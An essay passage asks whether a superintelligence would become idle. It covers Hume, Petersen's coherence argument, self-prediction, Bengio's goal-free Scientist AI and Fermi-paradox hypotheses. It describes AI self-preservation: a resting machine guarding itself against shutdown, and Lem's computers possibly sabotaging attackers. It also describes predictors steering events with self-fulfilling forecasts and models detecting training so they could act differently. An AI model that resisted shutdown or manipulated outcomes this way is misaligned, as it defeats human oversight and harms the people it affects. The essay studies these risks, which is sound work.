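Boyden's machine still wants to play video games. It needs electricity to do so, and the coming death of the sun gives it a reason to find another star. If it had decided that nothing temporary was worth doing, it would have no reason to play games either.

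### What a fact can do to a desire

Hume denied in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that a belief about the world can change a person's motives by itself. On his view, believing that the sun will burn out would not be enough to make you stop wanting to build things. Similarly, believing that it is raining gives you no reason to take an umbrella unless you want to keep something dry.

People often use Hume's view to argue that a superintelligence would not become kind merely by learning more. The same view also counts against the prediction that it would become idle, because if knowledge can't create a final goal, it can't remove one by itself either. Hume drew this conclusion himself, saying that only a contrary impulse can oppose a passion. So if learning that the sun will die stops a machine from building, the machine must already have wanted something that the sun's death affects, such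 as making something permanent.

Suppose a machine gains 1 unit of utility for each year that a garden blooms, and the garden blooms only if the machine tends it. The machine expected the garden to bloom for a trillion years but now learns that it will bloom for only five billion. The future is worth one two-hundredth of what the machine expected, but the machine keeps tending the garden because doing so is still worth five billion units and neglecting it is worth nothing.

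Now suppose it gains 1 unit if the garden blooms forever and nothing otherwise. If it is certain that the garden can't bloom forever, it is indifferent between watering the garden and paving it over. But if it doubts its physics even slightly, it has the same reason to keep watering as the paperclip machine had to keep recounting.

Hume accepted that learning a fact can end a desire that rests on a mistake. If you want a fruit because you think it is delicious, you stop wanting it when someone convinces you that it isn't. You also stop wanting to use a method when you learn it doesn't work. A defender of the idle superintelligence could claim that every desire rests on some mistake and would disappear once the mind corrected that mistake.

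Buddhist teaching comes close to the idea that a mind that knew everything would want nothing. It traces craving to ignorance, including ignorance of the impermanence of things and of the self, and holds that someone who fully understands these matters stops craving. This may be true of people, but it is hard to see why it would be true of every possible machine. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The machine could have an accurate view of the self, or no view at all, and still want to count sand.

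A being that stops craving need not stop acting either. According to tradition, the Buddha travelled and taught for about 45 years after his enlightenment.

Some philosophers reject Hume's view and think that a belief about what is worth doing can motivate someone without a separate desire. If they are right, a machine that worked only because it thought its work worthwhile might stop when it concluded that nothing was. This is a better reason to expect idleness than Boyden's, but it depends on two further claims. The first is that nothing is worth doing, which a machine could not learn from astronomical observations. The second is that the machine's motives depend on its beliefs about what is worth doing. Bostrom points out that even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at prediction and planning but lack the ability to understand those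 facts.

Even a machine that accepted both claims would have no reason to prefer doing nothing, because doing nothing would be no more worthwhile than anything else.

Readers of Alberto Romero's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge raised similar doubts about the idea of a superintelligence at rest. One wrote, "Show me the mechanism where intelligence self-neutralizes its goals." Another asked whether a machine would need feelings before it could be at peace. Romero replied that he thinks intelligence and consciousness are at least loosely correlated, but said this premise might be false.

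The second reader's question points to an ambiguity in the phrase "wants nothing", which can mean that a machine feels no desire or that it has no goals. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to argue about whether Stockfish, a chess program, "wants" to win. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that whether a machine really wants anything matters for predicting what it will do. Perhaps it does for some machines, but few people think Stockfish feels anything, and it will still take an undefended queen. A machine without feelings might likewise still pursue goals.

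### Could a mind reason its way to wanting nothing?

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, not how likely they are. It allows for a superintelligence that wants nothing, and conflicts only with the claim that intelligence by itself leads to wanting nothing. People have made similar claims about more attractive values. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page in Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists arguments that any AI would come to value novelty, beauty or fairness.

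Bostrom accepts some practical limits on which goals can be combined with intelligence. For instance, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Similarly, a mind that wanted nothing might not stay well informed for long, because it would have no reason to maintain instruments such as telescopes.

A mind that starts out with goals might lose them. Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent would deliberately change its final goals. In one, part of its utility function takes up more resources than that part is worth. Suppose a rule about comets takes up storage worth a millionth of a unit of utility, and has a one-in-a-billion chance of improving some future decision by 1 unit. The rule is worth only a billionth of a unit, so the agent deletes it. A nearly omniscient agent could identify many rules it would never need.

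But this wouldn't lead the agent to delete all its goals. Deleting the rule about comets is worthwhile because the agent can use the freed storage for its other goals. Once only one goal is left, deleting it would free storage that the agent had no use for. The agent might end up with very simple goals, but it would still have some.

An agent might also have a final goal about its own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to become the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. A designer could also build one that wants to become an agent without wants. Such a machine might erase its goals and stop. It would do so because of the goal its designer gave it, and could do so before it had learned anything about the galaxy.

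In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) challenges the idea that a machine's final goals stay fixed as its intelligence grows. He starts with how hard it is to program even a goal like maximizing paperclips. The programmer would have to decide whether staples count, and whether a paperclip still counts if it is 20 nanometres long or too flimsy to hold paper. Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

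Learning a final goal seems impossible. To improve its goal, a machine needs a standard for judging that goal, and the standard then looks like the machine's real final goal. Without one, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He answers that the machine can use coherence as its standard, by looking for a set of beliefs and goals that support one another and conflict as little as possible. He thinks this standard has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal.

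Petersen doesn't discuss whether such reasoning could end in wanting nothing. It might, because a mind with no goals has no conflicts between them, but that depends on how the machine measures coherence. Suppose it has three goals: to feed people, to keep them healthy and to turn every forest into farmland. The first two support each other, which adds 3 points. Feeding people and clearing forests support each other a little, which adds 1. Clearing forests harms people's health, which subtracts 4.

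| Goals the machine keeps | Score if support and conflict both count | Score if only conflict counts |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | −4 |
| Food and health | 3 | 0 |
| Food and farmland | 1 | 0 |
| Health and farmland | −4 | −4 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Petersen describes coherence as involving both support and tension, so his machine would have no reason to give up all its goals. If support counts, the machine keeps the goals of food and health. Even if only conflict counted, having no goals would tie with two other options as the most coherent choice.

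Petersen expects a superintelligence's reasoning to lead it to act. A machine that can copy and redesign itself will find no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its goals. He argues that it will also see that its human designers are related to it as it is to its descendants, and will treat their goals as relevant to its own. It will then extend this to everyone else's goals, and looking for coherence among all of them is very close to ethical reasoning. People rarely build expensive machines to have no goals, so a machine that learned from its designers' goals would probably find plenty to do.

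A superintelligence might also learn that people want to run their own affairs, and so interfere very little. It would look idle, but it would step in if it saw, for example, that a dam was about to fail.

Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, because his argument needs several claims to all be true. Six independent claims, each 82% likely, would all be true about 30% of the time. He also accepts that a machine with a very simple goal might not need to learn that goal, in which case his argument would offer no protection. He credits the philosopher Allan Gibbard with the further objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering seems possible. If so, a coherent hermit may be possible too, but coherence doesn't make one more likely.

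A machine that foresaw losing its goals might take steps beforehand. Petersen retells the philosopher Sharon Street's story of Hortense, who never cares about pain she will suffer on a future Tuesday. She books an operation for a Tuesday and saves money by having less anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might hire thugs to carry her to the hospital.

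Suppose a machine wants the galaxy to be full of thriving cities, and predicts that a thousand years of contemplation would leave it wanting nothing. It could avoid contemplation, or make servants that would keep building cities even after it stopped wanting them. If it knew itself better, it would see the danger sooner and have more time to prepare. This assumes that the machine has reason to protect its present goals, which *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes.

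### Getting some peace

A mind that wants rest, unlike one that wants nothing, has a goal that people can interfere with. One of Romero's readers asked how a superintelligence that wanted "eternal rest" would view "a planet of noisy, nosy humans" who could disturb it, or a universe that could smash the planet it lived on.

In Cicero's dialogue, Cotta raises an ancient version of this objection against the Epicureans, who thought that everything was made of atoms in constant motion. He asks why their happy god isn't afraid of being destroyed, since atoms are always hitting it. Epicureans placed the gods in the spaces between worlds, where they would be undisturbed. The only reply to Romero's reader was similar: "I would go far, far away and never come back, obviously."

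A machine could do less harm by moving far away than by removing its neighbours. But a computer built from whole planets would need an enormous amount of energy to move, and there are hazards elsewhere too. A machine that wants as much rest as possible has the same reasons to guard its surroundings as one that wants its paperclips to last. It would leave, hide or attack depending on which gave it the longest rest, unless it also cared about the people it would be attacking.

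Lem's story includes the possibility that a machine with no interest in power would still defend itself. The foreword assures readers that humanity is in no danger from GOLEM because it has no interest in power. While GOLEM is still giving lectures and Honest Annie is already silent, a group called the Hussites tries to blow them both up. On the first attempt, the brakes on the truck jam. Then a radio transmitter fails, two members get meningitis, a backup team is caught in a fire, and finally some dynamite explodes and kills four people. A physicist in the group marks the accidents on a map and finds that they are happening further and further from the machines. Lem never confirms that either computer caused them.

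A mind that truly wanted nothing would be harmless, but it would not defend itself, so anyone could switch it off, take it apart or give it new goals. In *“Superintelligence.com” Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Shapira and the AI developer Craig Kaplan debate whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive beside a "Caesar" AI that wanted to conquer the universe. A stoner that wanted nothing would survive only if Caesar left it alone or something else protected it. A stoner that wanted to survive might have to conquer some of the universe too.

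So a mind that wants nothing is safe to be near but unlikely to last. Wanting rest might help it last, but could also make it dangerous. To last without being dangerous, a machine would have to want both to go on resting and not to harm others, and neither goal would come from knowing almost everything.

### Whether an all-knowing agent could choose

Another argument for idleness, which does not involve desire, is that an agent that knew everything would already know what it was going to do, and so could never decide to do anything. Philosophers have discussed this mostly as a puzzle about God.

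In *Deliberation and Foreknowledge* (1964), Richard Taylor argued that nobody can deliberate about whether to do something if they already know what they will do. Tomis Kapitan developed the problem in *Can God Make Up His Mind?* (1984), where he argued that forming an intention also requires the matter to be open from the agent's point of view. Put together, the reasoning is as follows:

1. To make a decision is to settle what one will do.
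2. Nobody can settle a question if they already know the answer.
3. An all-knowing agent always knows what it will do.
4. So an all-knowing agent never makes a decision.

The first two premises fit ordinary experience. If you know that you will be in Leeds on Friday because you have promised to go and never break promises, you don't deliberate about whether to go, though you might still deliberate about which train to take.

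Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that the agent would be idle. The agent might already know that it will build a telescope, or that it will sit still, and in either case the argument shows only that it can't decide to do so. To conclude that the agent would do nothing, a defender of the argument would also have to assume that an agent never acts unless it makes a decision first.

In *Omniprescient Agency* (1992), David Hunt replied that an agent can act for a reason even if it already knows what it will do. Suppose an honest official knows that a contractor will offer her a bribe tomorrow and that she will refuse it. When he offers it, she refuses because taking it would be corrupt. That is still her reason, even though she never doubted that she would refuse, and she would have taken the money if it had been the repayment of a loan. Because she would have acted differently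 in that case, she also counts as an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test.

A supporter of Kapitan could say that the official settled the matter years ago, when she decided what sort of person to be, and that an agent that had always known its future would never have made such a decision. But an agent might always have had its intention and acted on it when the time came. It would then have built the telescope for a reason without ever having made up its mind.

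The order in which the agent finds things out also matters. Once a chess program has calculated that taking the queen is its best move, it can predict that it will take the queen. The prediction doesn't replace the choice, because the program based the prediction on the choice.

### A machine that tries to predict itself

Even if Hunt is wrong and deciding requires ignorance, premise 3 applies only to an agent that always knows what it will do. A short argument shows that a nearly omniscient machine can't always know this.

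Suppose someone claims to have written a program that takes a description of any machine and correctly prints "left" or "right" according to which way the machine will go. An engineer builds a machine that contains a copy of the program and a complete description of itself. The machine runs the program on that description, then goes the opposite way from the one printed. Whatever the program prints is wrong, so no such program exists. Any real forecasting program must sometimes make a mistake or fail to print an answer.

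This is a diagonal argument, the kind Alan Turing used in 1936 to show that no program can answer certain questions about what machines will do. A faster computer doesn't help, because the engineer can put the better forecasting program inside a bigger machine. The difficulty arises when the machine sees the forecast before it acts. An outside observer who keeps the forecast secret might predict the machine perfectly.

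Whether a machine can have a correct forecast of its own choice depends on how it responds to the forecast. Most machines don't deliberately contradict forecasts.

| How the machine responds | If the forecast is left | If the forecast is right | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | Left | Left | Left |
| Follows the forecast | Left | Right | Either |
| Contradicts the forecast | Right | Left | None |

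The machine that follows forecasts could correctly predict that it will go left or that it will go right. Both forecasts are fixed points, like those in Boyden's essay, because each leads to the action it predicts. The machine's ability to forecast therefore doesn't settle which way to go. If there is a power station on the left and a cliff on the right, it needs to consider which it prefers.

A machine might have good reason to contradict its forecasts. If an enemy can read them and wants to wait for it on the side it forecasts, the machine does better by going the other way. It can avoid being wrong by forecasting a probability instead of a direction. Suppose that whenever it forecasts a probability p of going left, it goes left with probability 1 − p. The forecast is accurate only if p = 1 − p, so p must be one half. The machine then knows the exact odds of its own choice but still has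 no idea which way it will go.

Even a machine that never contradicts itself takes time to find out what it will do. If a choice requires an hour of calculation and there is no shortcut, running an exact copy of itself won't give the machine the answer sooner, because the copy needs an hour too. During that hour, the machine doesn't know what it will choose, however much it knows about the rest of the galaxy. So even if Taylor and Kapitan are right about an omniscient God, the machine would still have a decision to make.

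## A predictor built to have no goals

Most of the machines described so far start with a goal and might later become idle because they reach it, lose it or run out of things to learn. A designer could instead build a machine that never has a goal and only estimates how likely things are. Such a machine might know almost everything and have no reason to act.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a predictor with no goals and called it the Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the danger in advanced AI comes from systems that pursue goals, and that people could get much of the benefit from a system that doesn't. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio has described the idea as "pure knowledge machines".

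### From data to a probability

The design has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions.

Suppose the data are readings from a dam, and the world model produces two theories. The first, that the dam is sound and a gauge is faulty, takes 10 bits to write down and gives the readings a probability of 0.2. The second, that the dam has a crack, takes 13 bits and gives the readings a probability of 0.8. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, so the faulty-gauge theory starts with eight times the weight of the crack theory. The crack theory gives the readings four times the probability, so the faulty-gauge theory ends up with twice the weight, or 2/3 against 1/3.

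If the dam has a 10% chance of failing this year under the first theory and a 70% chance under the second, the inference machine should answer 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 70%, or 30%. A system that used only the leading theory would answer 10%. Avoiding this kind of overconfidence is one of the main reasons for the design.

No computer could list every theory about the world, so the inference machine would be a neural network that learns to approximate the weighted average. Much of its training would use imaginary cases that the world model generates. It would take a question and a possible answer, return a probability, and keep no memory of the exchange, so it could not carry a plan from one question to the next.

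People write with goals in mind, and a machine that learned to imitate their writing might pick up those goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling every record either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as something somebody said. The machine would learn, for example, that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards. It would have to work out separately how likely the claim is to be true and why anyone would make it.

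Their other main rule is that training must never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. If a forecast calms a market or pleases a customer, the predictor can't be rewarded for that. The rule also forbids engineers to train two versions and keep the one whose answers had better effects when used.

Separate code, which people can inspect, would handle searches and other actions. As a guardrail, the code would use the predictor to estimate how much more likely releasing an answer would make a specified harm, and withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

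### How this differs from an agent that has stopped

According to the 2025 proposal, an agent needs intelligence, the ability to act and goals to be dangerous. The Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with very little ability to act and no goals. On this account, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A program trained only to estimate accurately how likely a photograph is to show a cat has no such preference. It would have a slight preference if its designers artificially gave cats twice the weight of dogs.

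For any question, the Scientist AI's data and starting assumptions determine one correct probability, and its only job is to get as close to that probability as possible. It therefore always has a best answer to aim for, unlike a knowledge-seeker with nothing left to learn, which has no reason to prefer one action over another.

A predictor built to have no goals would be inactive because of its design. Even if it worked perfectly, it would show only that a mind built this way could learn a great deal without becoming active, not that learning enough makes a mind idle.

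The predictor would still answer questions. If an engineer asks whether a dam will fail, the predictor tells her, and she might then evacuate the valley below. Its answer would then have had a large effect on the world, even though the predictor had no preference about whether people stayed or left.

### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. TRT World reported that it started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported that by January 2026 Bengio was "very convinced" that people could build AI without hidden goals. His confidence came from a line of research rather than a single discovery.

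The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues is LawZero's most detailed case for the design. It includes definitions and a theorem, and it states what the labelling of records must achieve, but it doesn't give a finished method for labelling them. LawZero's research page also lists a non-technical overview and a study of existing language models. In the study, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence was affected. Models from three families could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Engineers use one of the study's types of disturbance in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. This matters for any safety case because a system that can distinguish training from use could behave differently in each.

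None of this work reports results from a complete Scientist AI, so the claims that the design is safe and useful still rest mostly on argument. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by the chip company Nvidia to train and test the main components on a large scale.

### Two forecasts that both come true

Publishing a prediction can change what happens, which brings back the tie the design was meant to avoid. Suppose a predictor publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 50%, customers leave their money where it is and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it is 50% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would therefore both be correct.

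If training penalizes the predictor by the square of its error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0, the average penalty for a 5% forecast of failure is 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05², or 0.0475.

| Published forecast | Chance of failure after publication | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

The forecast that makes the bank fail receives about a fifth of the penalty, because an almost certain event is easier to predict. A predictor trained to reduce the penalty by any means would publish the 99% forecast. It would do so without any hostility toward the bank, and knowing more about how customers respond to forecasts would make it better at causing the failure.

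An online discussion titled *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* gives the example of a medical report that predicts a painful death and frightens the patient so badly that the prediction comes true. One participant replied that a machine designed as a tool would separate finding the answer from choosing how to present it, so it wouldn't choose a presentation to make the answer true.

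The usual fix is to train the predictor as if nobody will act on its answers. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed one way to do this, called a counterfactual oracle. A random process seals some of the answers before anyone can read them, and only the sealed answers count towards the predictor's score. When nobody sees the forecast, customers don't panic and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. A forecast of 5% still has an average penalty of 0.0475, but the average penalty for a forecast of 99% is now 0.93, so training favours the 5% forecast.

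Bengio and colleagues get a similar result by training on a fixed record of the past. What happens after the predictor publishes an answer can't affect the training that produced the predictor. They treat publication as an outside intervention, so a user can ask what would happen to the bank if someone published 99%, or if nobody published anything. The predictor can describe the panic accurately even though training never rewarded it for causing one.

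The separate code still has to select which forecast to publish. It looks for forecasts that would be right even after publication, and here it finds two. It then chooses between them using a rule that people have written and can check. If the rule counts bank failures as harmful, the code picks 5%. The guardrail would also favor 5%, because publishing that forecast leaves the odds of failure unchanged, while publishing 99% raises them from 1:19 to 99:1, a nearly 1,900-fold increase.

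For some questions, no forecast stays accurate once it is published. If drivers avoid a road whenever the published chance of a traffic jam is at least 50%, the chance might be 10% after such a forecast and 90% after any lower one. Any number the predictor publishes will be wrong, as with the machine that always contradicts its forecasts. The code could publish the number with the smallest error, which here is 50%, or publish nothing.

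Somebody therefore still has to decide which outcomes are better, but the decision is written in a rule that people can read, which is an improvement on a preference hidden in a neural network. Because the preference is in the rule, a speculator betting against the bank could write a different rule and get the 99% forecast.

### Steering with accurate forecasts

A predictor could conceivably use a long series of accurate forecasts to steer events. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker on a line. At each step, the marker moves one place left or right, and the chance that it moves right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate. A predictor could steer the marker to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right. The marker would end up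 hovering around +10.

They rule this out by requiring the predictor to treat outcomes alike if its starting assumptions give no reason to distinguish them. Left and right are mirror images here, so if the predictor forecasts 75% for a move to the right from +5, it must forecast 75% for a move to the left from −5. At zero, it must forecast 50%. The steering predictor breaks this rule because it would push the marker to the right from both +5 and −5.

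The rule doesn't prevent all steering. A predictor that always pushed the marker towards zero would treat left and right alike, so it would pass. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the amount of protection depends on how many such symmetries there are. In real life, a bank that survives is not the mirror image of one that fails, so the symmetry may give little protection in the cases people care about most.

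The example also shows how to look for a goal in a system's behavior. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) presents a method for calculating whether a system is better described as an agent or as a device. It draws on the view that a system has goals to the extent that attributing beliefs and desires to it captures patterns in what it does. Saying that a predictor wanted banks to fail would help people predict what it did next if it repeatedly chose forecasts that ruined banks over harmless ones that would have been just as accurate, but would add nothing if its choices showed no such pattern.

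Kenton and colleagues' test gives a less clear answer. A predictor that allows for the effects of publication would change its forecast if customers stopped panicking, so it does adapt to how its output influences the world. But it would adapt to stay accurate, whatever happened to the bank. The counterfactual oracle wouldn't change its forecast, because it answers as though nobody will read it.

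### Choosing where to look

Accurate prediction often depends on choosing what to observe, which is a kind of action. A doctor who is unsure about a diagnosis, for example, orders a blood test. A predictor that could only wait for data would be less accurate than one that could collect more.

Some of these choices are internal. The 2026 design includes a component that suggests which explanations to consider for each question, since there isn't time to consider them all. This choice about what to compute affects only the machine's own calculation, so a machine that did nothing else would still be idle.

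Bengio and colleagues would leave outside observations to the separate code or to people. For example, the predictor could estimate how much each of two blood tests would reduce its uncertainty, and a doctor would order one. If a learned component chose the searches, its success would depend on making the answer to the current question more accurate, not on bringing about some result in the world. The predictor itself could not learn by trial and error, because that would reward it for the effects of its output.

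This keeps the predictor passive, but the component that chooses observations, like the knowledge-seeking agent with the light bulbs, could favour a destructive test over a harmless one. Limiting that component to one question at a time and to harmless tools would help. People would have to set those limits, because accuracy alone doesn't supply them.

The problem is much larger for a machine that is supposed to know almost everything. A predictor trained on a fixed record can't maintain Bradbury's telescopes, and its knowledge of the galaxy starts going out of date the day the record ends. It could remain both passive and nearly omniscient only if somebody kept collecting data and training new versions, which would take a great deal of activity.

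### Whether training would leave out goals

A machine might acquire a goal that nobody meant to give it, such as accuracy. A machine that wanted to be accurate would have reason to get more computers and to stop people from switching it off. Bengio and colleagues reply that predictors become more accurate in training only by fitting the record better. Getting more computers doesn't improve the fit to a fixed record, so training never rewards trying to get them.

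A dangerous predictor might still emerge by accident, and their theorem limits the probability of this:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C

If randomly initialized predictors are sorted into groups with similar training scores, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

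The theorem follows easily once R and C are known, but Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. In their example, a predictor serving as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

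But the errors might share a single cause. If a predictor has a 1% chance of mistakenly learning that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, and that belief leads to all 10,000 errors, the chance of all of them occurring is 1%. Bengio and colleagues don't assume in the theorem that errors are independent, and they recognize that a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous. They expect such a misunderstanding to conflict with other evidence and so raise the training penalty. This is reasonable, but only experiments can show how often it happens.

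The theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or from people misusing the predictor. It doesn't fully solve the problem of a network whose answers leave out information it has learned.

The design is still coherent. Knowledge does not by definition require a preference, and the self-fulfilling forecasts show how a preference could arise, but not that one must. A system could estimate the consequences of every possible action, including its own answers, without tending to choose one over another. It is much less certain that ordinary training can produce such a system at a superhuman level.

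### The pressure to turn tools into agents

A predictor with no goals would still be useful to people who have them. The writer Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes the best-known case that people would turn such a predictor into an agent. By a tool AI he means one that only supplies information, leaving people to approve and carry out every action. He uses "want" as a figure of speech. He claims that people will keep turning tool AIs into agents because agents will be more useful and more intelligent.

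A machine that acts by itself can be much faster than one that waits for a person's approval. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and the machine takes a second to work out each one. It would finish in about 17 minutes by itself, but the job would take about 17 hours if a person spent a minute approving each step. A company that removed the person would save a day's wages and beat a competitor that didn't, at least until something went wrong.

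Gwern claims that a system learns and thinks better if it can choose its own data, experiments and calculations, and that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". The Scientist AI's designers nevertheless expect to need less data than others, because the rules that govern the world may be much shorter than a list of answers about it. They give the example of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code. The program AlphaGo became better than any human by training on games generated from those rules. But AlphaGo was trained to win, so its success doesn't show that a machine without a goal could have done as well.

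In 2026, Bengio and colleagues argued that their predictor could in principle retain everything a language model learns from the same text with the same amount of computing, but they had not tested this. If they are right, a goal-free predictor could know as much as a present-day language model after its first stage of training, but it might still be worse at long tasks where trial and error helps.

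Companies' use of AI since 2025 fits Gwern's commercial prediction well. Language models begin as predictors of text. Developers then reward them for answers that people like and, increasingly, for sequences of actions that solve a problem. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported that OpenAI and Google were already investing heavily in systems that plan and act when LawZero was launched in June 2025. Seven months later, Infobae reported Bengio's acceptance that most leading laboratories still favoured agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that laboratories are building agents because their users want them. They also think that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whatever its developers intend.

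These systems are weaker evidence about whether a Scientist AI would become an agent by itself. Their developers trained them to imitate people and then rewarded them for results, which is what the Scientist AI's designers propose to avoid. They show what companies choose to build when agents are profitable, and companies with a Scientist AI would face the same choice.

Turning the predictor into an agent would take very little work, and the 2025 proposal describes how a user could do it. A short program queries the predictor for what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the predicted action, adds the result to the next query and repeats. The predictor is unchanged and still has no memory or preferences, but the program supplies both, so the combined system pursues the goal.

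An online post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes how someone might turn a tool AI into an agent without planning to. Suppose the owner asks the AI for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. The AI is probably the most capable of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. If asked, a Scientist AI might just report that the plan had a 90% chance of success with the AI in charge and a 40% chance without it. The owner would then put it in charge, even though the AI had not been trying to gain power.

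The guardrail could refuse questions that looked like part of a dangerous plan, but many of the questions in such a plan would look harmless one at a time, and the guardrail's owner could remove it. Bengio told Fortune magazine, according to Infobae, that even a safe method could be misused and would also need strong governance. In a later CBS News interview, *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he said he wanted companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI.

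LawZero expects to attach its predictor to agents as a guardrail that estimates whether an action is harmful before the agent takes it. This could make the agents much safer while still letting them act. Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. So the most capable predictors might be used mostly inside active systems, approving or blocking thousands of actions a day.

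A well-made predictor would probably stay passive in the narrow sense that it would never start asking itself questions. But it would not stay passive in use unless people kept it that way, because anyone with access could build a system that uses its predictions to pursue a goal. A satisficer might decide to build a maximizer because doing so was good enough, but a predictor could become part of a goal-seeking system without deciding anything. It would also have no reason to resist, since it has no goals.

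## Civilizations that stay at home

A mind with many goals might still leave distant places alone because acting there would take more effort than it was worth. The most detailed arguments about this come from attempts to explain why nobody has found any sign of aliens. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were. The galaxy is about ten billion years old, and a probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in about ten million years. If technological civilizations were common, some of them should have reached every star in the galaxy before humans existed. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between this expectation and an apparently lifeless sky.

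In some proposed solutions to the Fermi paradox, advanced civilizations exist but keep to themselves. Machines would probably run such a civilization, so these proposals are also predictions about what superintelligences do.

### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart published his transcension hypothesis in 2012. As Ivliev (2026) summarizes it in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, advanced civilizations move inward, towards dense and efficient computation, instead of spreading outward. In his subtitle, Smart makes the stronger claim that they "invariably leave our universe". In 2006 Bradbury, who designed the star-sized computer, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković made the less exotic proposal that advanced civilizations would value efficient computing over expansion. If they also used almost no energy, nearly any number of them could hide in the thinly populated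 halo around the galaxy.

Both proposals depend on a civilization wanting to compute well, not on how much it knows. Efficiency alone is a weak reason to stay at home. Suppose a civilization learns to do a hundred times as much thinking with each joule of energy. Every star, including its own, is then a hundred times as useful to it. It would ignore the other stars only if it already had as much energy as it could use, or if fetching more took too much effort.

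Ivliev adds that a civilization could use nearly all its resources for computing at home and still put a tiny fraction into backups around other stars, in case of a disaster. He thinks it would forgo the backups only if it saw no chance of a disaster at home or placed no value on its own long-term survival.

### Waiting for a colder universe

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) proposes that advanced civilizations are asleep, waiting for the universe to cool because a joule of energy will then allow far more computation. The paper calls this the aestivation hypothesis, after the animals that sleep through hot summers.

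The argument starts from the formula for the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature, in kelvins, of whatever absorbs the heat. Halving the temperature halves the energy. Even a computer with reversible steps has to erase some bits to correct errors and clear new memory.

The coldest convenient place to send heat is usually the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now at about 3 K and cools as space expands. But because the expansion is accelerating, space will always contain a little radiation of its own, which sets a minimum temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K.

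| Time from now | Temperature | Least energy per erasure | Erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.5 × 10²² |
| 270 billion years | 10⁻⁸ K | 9.6 × 10⁻³² J | 1.0 × 10³¹ |
| 1.4 trillion years | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 3.9 × 10⁵² |

The last row allows about 10³⁰ times as many erasures per joule as the first. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth, converted to energy at that point, would power more computation than the whole observable universe would if converted today. They expect a smaller gain in practice, because below about 10⁻⁸ K quantum effects cause errors that further cooling doesn't prevent. A computer that started at that temperature would still get about 300 million times as much computation from each joule as it would today.

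Waiting is worthwhile only if the energy is still there at the end. If a civilization has the same small chance of losing everything each year, that risk cancels the entire 10³⁰ gain once it reaches ln(10³⁰) / (1.4 × 10¹²), or about one in 20 billion per year.

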